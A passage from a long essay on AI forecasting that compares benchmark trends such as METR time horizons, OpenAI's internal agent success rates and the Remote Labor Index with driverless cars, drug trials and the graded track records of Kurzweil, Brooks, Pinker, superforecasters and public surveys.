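| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80 percent horizon for October matches Naam's, but only after he adjusted OpenAI's data upward. OpenAI's own figure is lower, so its agents must fail at short tasks more often than the curve predicts. Naam's adjustment allows for failures that may not be the agent's fault, such as when researchers ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or when the agent's tools break.

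Failures of this kind affect an 80 percent horizon far more than a 50 percent one. A model that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks and has METR's usual slope, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, has an 80 percent horizon of 24 minutes. If one request in ten were impossible, the model would have to succeed on 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which it could do only on tasks of less than 11 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon would fall by a much smaller proportion, from 120 minutes to 93. If one request in five were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80 percent success rate.

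That may also explain why the two horizons in the table grew so differently. Naam stresses that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Growth was also slow when calculated from March to October, with a doubling time of about 19 months. But the 50 percent horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. Two success rates per month are too few to be sure of the difference, especially at 80 percent, where the curve extends well outside the data. Still, they suggest that AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable on short ones.

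Employers have good reason to care about dependability, since real work includes vague requests and broken tools. But people fail for the same reasons. Even on OSWorld, where the instructions are fairly clear, people completed only 72 percent of the tasks, so they would have failed the benchmark as a whole under an 80 percent standard.

### Whose sixteen minutes?

METR bases its task lengths on how long skilled people take when they are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's classifier was estimating the time of an experienced researcher, a 16-minute task there could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

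Naam acknowledges the tenfold difference and replies that the gaps he found are larger than that. He is right, but the size of the remaining gap matters a great deal to a forecaster. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is 20 months of progress and a threefold gap is less than seven. He also notes that exponential growth can close large gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His case therefore depends mostly on his evidence that real-world horizons are growing more slowly.

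The researchers' choice of tasks makes that growth hard to measure. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could also hide improvement. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, and if they give a better agent harder jobs, its success rate may stay flat even as it improves. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but nobody actually needed those tasks done.

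Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run but only 35 percent of requests to launch one. Their success rate was 69 percent on communication tasks, 58 percent on analysis, 43 percent on research infrastructure and 25 percent on writing the software that runs finished models.

Agents with such a mixed record can still be very useful. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. These researchers work for the company that sells the agents and presumably don't pay for them, but they know better than most where the agents fail.

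METR's newest tests include work that no program can score. In one, models design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year ago METR rated the best evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

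### Freelance work

The commentator Richard Hanania, who thinks AI is a normal technology, cites an article by Naam as a reason to doubt capability graphs and prefers market indicators. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a market test than most benchmarks. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about eleven and a half hours. AI agents get the same brief and files, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

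The best agent in October 2025 managed this on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is the best evidence that progress carries over to less tidy work, because the projects are long and no program decides whether the result is good. They are still tidier than many jobs, because each comes with a finished brief and the agent doesn't have to attend meetings or work out what the client's boss wants.

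A rising success rate can suddenly make an AI agent cheaper than a person. If running an agent on a project costs $10 and checking the result costs $40, each usable result costs $2,000 at a success rate of 2.5 percent and $121 at 41.3 percent. If a freelancer would charge $200, the agent is cheaper once its success rate rises above 25 percent, so a client might see no benefit for years and then a large one within months.

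A model that succeeds half the time is useful only when someone can easily check the result and a failure does little harm. Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. With METR's usual slope, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 8 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many very short tasks, so the 12-minute figure only illustrates how steeply the horizon falls as the required reliability rises. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but they start from a much lower level.

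### From the desert to the freeway

Driving requires far better than 99 percent reliability. Driverless cars are also the longest-running test of whether progress under controlled conditions carries over to the physical world. In March 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. In the next race, 19 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

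Anyone extrapolating from those two races would have expected driverless taxis soon, and many people in the industry did. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, eight years later. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

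Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November. Some skeptics correctly expected driverless cars to arrive later than forecast, but those who doubted that the technology would ever work were wrong.

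The remaining failures tend to involve unusual situations, and a car that is much safer than a person on average can still misread a scene that almost any person would understand. On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one had no fix yet.

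Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had had very little time to evolve, so the skills people find effortless may be the most complicated.

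Driverless cars also learn from the road more slowly than a model learns from a proof checker. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that, to show with 95 percent confidence that they are safer than that, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

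A larger fleet of self-driving cars collects miles faster, and engineers can simulate dangerous scenes instead of waiting for them, but a company first has to build the fleet and know which scenes to simulate. Cars had been driving themselves on public roads for more than a decade before Waymo accumulated 270 million driverless miles. After a major software change, some of the old evidence may no longer apply.

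### Can intelligence speed up a clinical trial?

The problem is more severe in medicine. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay about Kurzweil's singularity, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued that no intelligence, however great, could work out how the body ages from published research alone, because the necessary facts aren't in it. Somebody has to do the experiments, and these can't go faster than cells, animals and patients respond, so proving that a treatment helps people survive for five years takes at least five years.

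The arithmetic supports Kelly's argument if intelligence speeds up only the thinking. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, five in the laboratory and seven in trials on people. An AI that reduced the laboratory work to a single day would cut the total to about seven years, making the process only 1.7 times as fast. An AI a thousand times more intelligent would save at most one more day, because the trials would still take seven years.

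Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted much of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he listed the speed of the outside world among the limits on what intelligence can do. He still predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. One of his reasons is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many.

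AI could also help researchers choose which drugs to test. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. This is the best answer to Kelly, because intelligence could reduce the number of slow trials needed for each medicine even if it couldn't make any trial faster. It is uncertain whether AI can predict that well, since much of the evidence it would learn from also has to come from patients.

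The speedup Amodei estimates would still be extraordinary, but it is much smaller than the one in mathematics in 2026, when 34 years' worth of problems were solved in six months. A forecaster applying a trend from mathematics to another field should therefore find out how long that field takes to test whether an idea is right, since Lean can check a proof in seconds or minutes but a cancer trial takes years.

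### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kelly raised a more basic objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 article in Wired: there is no single thing called intelligence for the charts to measure. He thinks of intelligence as a mixture of many abilities, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but neither has a place on a single scale that runs up to humans and beyond. He therefore thinks "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

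In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem. He wrote that understanding "does not obey Moore's Law" because people gain knowledge by forming explanations and testing them against reality, and running an algorithm faster doesn't replace that.

Scott Alexander answered this kind of objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence to strength. Strength isn't one quantity either, since somebody can have strong arms and weak legs. But people who are strong in one way are usually strong in others, and it makes sense to call a champion boxer stronger than somebody's grandmother. He thinks intelligence is similarly a bundle of related abilities. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better at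 logic puzzles. He adds that AI developers made more progress once they tried to scale up intelligence in general instead of building each ability separately.

The test data mostly support Alexander. Ho and colleagues could put 179 models on a single scale because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Kelly's squirrel doesn't refute that, since a general correlation can have exceptions. But his point about separate scales describes current AI fairly well. One model had a time horizon of an hour in programming but only about a minute or two in operating a computer, a much wider gap than most people have.

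But Alexander's answer doesn't resolve Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale with equal units. One extra point on a benchmark could mean a large gain in ability or almost none. Strength has the same problem. The boxer is clearly stronger than the grandmother, but how many times stronger depends on which lift is used to compare them.

A forecast therefore depends on which tasks are measured. A company that wants to know when AI could run a hospital ward or choose its research projects can't get the date from a chart of programming tasks, even if both abilities improve together. It needs at least two measurements of how well AI does that kind of work, taken far enough apart to show a rate of improvement. Nobody has yet made even one such measurement for most jobs.

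## Who has been more accurate so far, forecasters or skeptics?

People who expected fast progress have been more accurate about AI's test scores, mathematics and revenue, while skeptics have been more accurate about driverless cars and household robots. Most people on both sides correctly expected little effect on the wider economy by now. Forecasters' accuracy ratings depend a good deal on who grades the predictions, and Kurzweil's are the clearest example.

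### Kurzweil's 94 percent

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009 in enough detail to check. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions in the book and graded 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Together those make up 94 percent. By October he was counting 147 predictions for 2009, which he reviewed in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He is usually credited with 115 correct and 12 essentially correct, and Luu notes that people often repeat the resulting figure of 86 percent.

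Independent graders were much less generous. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited separately, gave 30 percent and 57 percent. Volunteers rated his predictions for 2019, from the same book, even lower, judging 24 percent at least weakly true and 67 percent at least weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

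A little of the gap comes from predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct," meaning that they would come true late but within a few years. Without them, his scores fall to 82 percent and 78 percent, still far above anyone else's.

Loose wording explains part of the disagreement over Kurzweil's accuracy. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he stood by that prediction. But IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to reach only about 25 percent of the memory market, and 6 percent of the rest, by 2015. He also defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he had never called them common. One reader of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil uses "common" for anything a person can buy, at any price.

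Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50 percent. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction about intelligent roads would mark it false. Counting predictions separately can also lower Kurzweil's score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a strict grader counts four misses where Kurzweil might count one.

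None of these scores accounts for how difficult each prediction was. Kurzweil gets much credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but the French were already using almost three million terminals that way in 1987. Other predictions were much bolder. Another reader noted that speech recognition and live translation became good only shortly before 2019, and said nobody could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from the methods then in use. Although Kurzweil's method is to extrapolate hardware trends, this reader thought he had done better on software than on hardware, where he expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon.

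A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it. Ray Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Volunteers who assessed his predictions had good grounds to reject both claims, but the pandemic made them roughly right for part of 2020.

Ray Kurzweil's most important forecast, that a machine will pass as human by 2029, is still unresolved. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor.

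### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoided most of these problems by writing the questions first. From June to October 2022, it ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and FRI scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

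The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results before they happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
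| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. One likely reason is that the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. So the experts may have owed their better AI forecasts partly to a general optimism about technology.

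Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both experts and superforecasters expected much too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had corrected for this, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

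### Good on tests, poor on revenue

A more bullish group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted, about a year ahead, how capable AI would be at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, they forecast a score of 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were too low for computer use (60 percent, against an actual 72.6) and cybersecurity (62, against 82), and too high for fixing software bugs (88, against 80.9).

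The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterward. These errors offset each other when the two groups were pooled, so the combined forecast was very close to the result.

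The same people badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58 percent did. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

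Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found larger misses. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had an interest in showing that doubters were wrong, but he judged that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress.

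The table combines forecasts from both reviews.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
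| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey median) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey median) | 0.6% |
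| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Being right about one measure was little help in predicting the others. Someone who correctly predicted the test scores would have been wrong to conclude that AI would transform the economy by 2026, and someone who saw little change in the job market would have been wrong to conclude that test scores had stalled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict. Revenue is the obvious exception, since it grew faster than even the optimists expected.

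The revenue figures are less reliable than the test scores, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. Adding the roughly $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September brings the total to about $115 billion, so the superforecasters still predicted too little revenue. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, now looks much too high.

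The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, and the computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted this progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

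One of the most accurate forecasts was also one of the most aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the world after 18 months was where the scenario had put it after 13 to 16. The hardest part of the scenario to believe was still to come. The authors had written the scenario as their single most likely story, and their median date was somewhat later.

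### Brooks's "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record of any skeptic. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

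Many people in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He said driverless taxis would serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. At the end of 2025 Waymo served five and had promised five more for 2026. He said electric cars would reach 30 percent of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help old people wash and get out of bed, or one that could carry a package from a van into a house. He has yet to see a convincing demonstration of either.

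Brooks also kept a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic therefore applies to the leaders of AI companies in 2025 and 2026, and would have badly misled anyone who applied it to driverless cars.

Most of Brooks's predictions give only an earliest date, which makes them easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the thing happens sooner, and it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. A forecaster could score almost perfectly by choosing very late dates. Brooks's dates deserve credit because they were bold when the industry was promising the same things years sooner. His record is more mixed where he also set a deadline. He said the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and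 large language models did so in 2023, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. He also said that space-tourist flights to the edge of space would be running more than once a week by 2026, and they are not.

Brooks's hardest prediction to grade is that driverless taxis that pick people up and drop them off wherever they like would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of counting it as a miss, because Waymo's cars need help from remote staff when they are stuck. That dependence caused problems during a power cut in December 2025, when cars waiting for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights blocked intersections across the city. Still, people ride in these cars every day with nobody at the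 wheel, and a neutral grader would probably say that Brooks had been too pessimistic. Kurzweil defends his prediction about eyeglass displays in much the same way, by insisting on the interpretation that favors him.

But Brooks has also made his own test harder by agreeing, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, to count cars with remote helpers toward the 50 cities in his prediction. He still expects to be right. In the same post, he graded that prediction and six others before their dates had arrived. He marked six correct and conceded that the one about frequent flights to the edge of space had been too optimistic. Nineteen predictions remain, none of them due before 2030.

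Brooks's scorecard covers only what he chose to predict. In 2018 he nearly forecast when Bitcoin, then around $14,000, would fall to $200, but he decided he knew too little about it. He also made no forecast about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and was greatly surprised when its total launches went from 46 to 582 in eight years. More importantly for AI, his list contains nothing about writing software or proving theorems. His good record is evidence about machines that have to work in streets and homes, and it can't be compared with Todd's results because the two men forecast different things.

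### Pinker and the trophies

Steven Pinker's statements are harder to grade because they came without dates or thresholds. Alexander collected several in a 2026 open letter to him. In 2022 both took part in a debate about whether larger models would be more capable. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wrong answers when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander argued that later models would stop making such mistakes, and by Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer the question correctly.

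That year, Alexander writes, Pinker observed that AI still could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." On METR's measure it did. The time horizon grew roughly 600-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Pinker could fairly reply that a time horizon isn't intelligence. But in that case there was no agreed way to test his doubt, so no result could have proved him right or wrong.

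Alexander is arguing against Pinker and chose which statements to quote, so the list isn't a fair sample of what Pinker has said about AI. Pinker's main objection is that intelligence isn't one boundless quantity and that knowledge has to come from testing ideas against reality. This could be true however well GPT-7 does, but it doesn't help predict which problems AI will solve next year. When Pinker did give an opinion on that, he was too pessimistic.

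### Did extending the line beat the experts?

FRI compared forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

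This result provides little evidence about AI, although it looks like a clear win for extrapolation. A forecast of no change would have missed all four AI results in the tournament table, so the algorithm must have earned its good score on other questions. FRI explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a straight line is hard to beat on those.

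The evidence on AI itself is patchier, but it mostly favors extrapolating trends. Epoch AI suspects that people underestimated the cybersecurity benchmark partly because they reasoned about how hard it was instead of extending the existing scores. Todd says he set many of his early forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one turned out to be right. But extrapolation gave forecasts of revenue that were too low. Many respondents assumed it would grow two to three times a year. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion, and actual growth was nearly fivefold.

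FRI also made an extrapolation that people can now check. It scores forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in 15 months. FRI projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

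The projection has held up well. FRI's analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters, and in September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result, saying that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but this evidence covers few cases and the company's business depends on superforecasters. In the latest comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance, after leading by 20 points a year earlier.

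### Four misses or one?

There are fewer separate tests here than there seem to be. If the four AI results in FRI's tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models were behind all of them. If the four always happened together or not at all, the chance of all four would be at most that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent, or about one in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are one in 500 and one in 12. The right figure for each group lies between its two extremes, probably nearer the one that assumes the results happen together. An event with a one in 43 chance is evidence against a forecaster, but not conclusive evidence.

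Within each record, several predictions were right or wrong for the same reason. Reasoning models raised the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks at about the same time, so Todd's misses on AI tests largely have one cause. Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed because he expected convincing virtual reality, and several of Brooks's succeeded because Waymo expanded slowly.

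People also remember forecasts selectively. Schmidt's prediction about mathematics and Kurzweil's 1980s forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 are famous because they came true. Ajeya Cotra's median date of 2052 and the S-curve that put AI's slowdown in 2025 are easy to find because their authors published the calculations. Many vaguer forecasts were probably just as far off, but nobody can grade them.

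We also can't use accuracy over three years to identify whom to trust about the next thirty. In FRI's data, participants' scores on the resolved questions were almost uncorrelated with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better than people who expected them later. FRI's next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

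## When does trust in a trend become faith?

Trust in a trend becomes faith when no measurement could weaken it. By that standard, most people who publish AI forecasts with specific dates are not relying on faith, even those who have been badly wrong. But both believers and skeptics also make claims that nobody could check. The general public is harder to classify because people's answers change so much depending on the question.

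### What the public expects

Most Americans expect AI to match human experts and then surpass them, at least when a pollster describes such systems to them first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superhuman AI. Respondents read that "expert-level" AI would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that "superhuman" AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Seventy-five percent thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, and 15 percent thought technical obstacles or the government would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent.

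According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The survey's descriptions may have encouraged these answers. Respondents had read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow within months or weeks.

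YouGov (2026) asked a plainer question and got a very different answer. From March 31 to April 2, 2026, it asked 1,099 American adults how AI compares with people who do various tasks professionally, and how it will compare in ten years. The table gives the share who answered "much better" or "somewhat better".

| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
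| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |

Anyone who accepted the pocket-computer argument would expect large increases in ten years, but the largest increase for any of the 22 tasks was nine points. Only 28 percent expected AI to be better than professional scientists by 2036. Six months earlier, about half of the other sample had expected that by 2030 there would be an AI that met a definition that included making discoveries far beyond what human researchers could achieve. AI did not get worse in those six months, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of the difference.

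People can also give conflicting answers within one survey. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults about several possible futures, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", while 64 percent thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. At least a quarter of respondents must have called both likely, though both could come true only if AI caught up with people and then stopped.

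Short timelines are not new either. A 2018 survey asked Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, as defined in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance of such machines by 2028, according to AI Impacts. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median adult again expected human-level and superhuman AI soon. Respondents to that survey decided for themselves what the terms meant.

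In July 2026, Americans disagreed even about AI's present abilities. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33 percent said AI already thinks better than the average person, 29 percent said worse, and 25 percent said about the same. Opinions this changeable hardly count as faith. The charge better fits people who have committed themselves to a forecast.

### Newton and the iPhone

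Rodney Brooks argues that some claims about future AI rest on faith because people can't test them. In an essay on mistaken AI predictions, Brooks (2017) imagines showing Isaac Newton an iPhone that plays music and displays the *Principia*. Newton has no idea how it works, so he can't tell what it is unable to do, and he might suppose that it will run forever without recharging. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with a technology far enough beyond today's, and that whatever they say about it is "no longer falsifiable". When he questions fears about future AI, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he calls "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument".

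He is right about that exchange, because someone who answers every obstacle by imagining an AI powerful enough to overcome it has not given a reason to expect such an AI. But Newton would probably also have failed to guess that the phone could reach somebody on another continent, so not knowing a technology's limits doesn't justify low expectations any more than it justifies high ones.

The objection also doesn't apply to a forecast with a date and a clear threshold. Brooks jokes that followers of one "Singularity prophet" expect the day of salvation in 2029, "as it has been written". That is Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, and having a date makes the claim testable. Nobody can refute "AI will surpass us eventually", because there is always another year to wait. A single success would refute "AI will never surpass us", but no number of failures could prove it.

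Brooks accepted that human-like AI was possible in principle but thought it "far, far further away" than many pundits claimed. This view was no easier to test than the claims he was criticizing until he published dated predictions four months later.

### Kelly's missing evidence

Kevin Kelly's complaint is that believers had too little to go on. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of his 2017 article on his own website, he lists five assumptions behind the idea that a superhuman AI will soon take over:

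- AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.
- Developers will make it a general-purpose intelligence like ours.
- Human intelligence can run on silicon.
- Intelligence can increase without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

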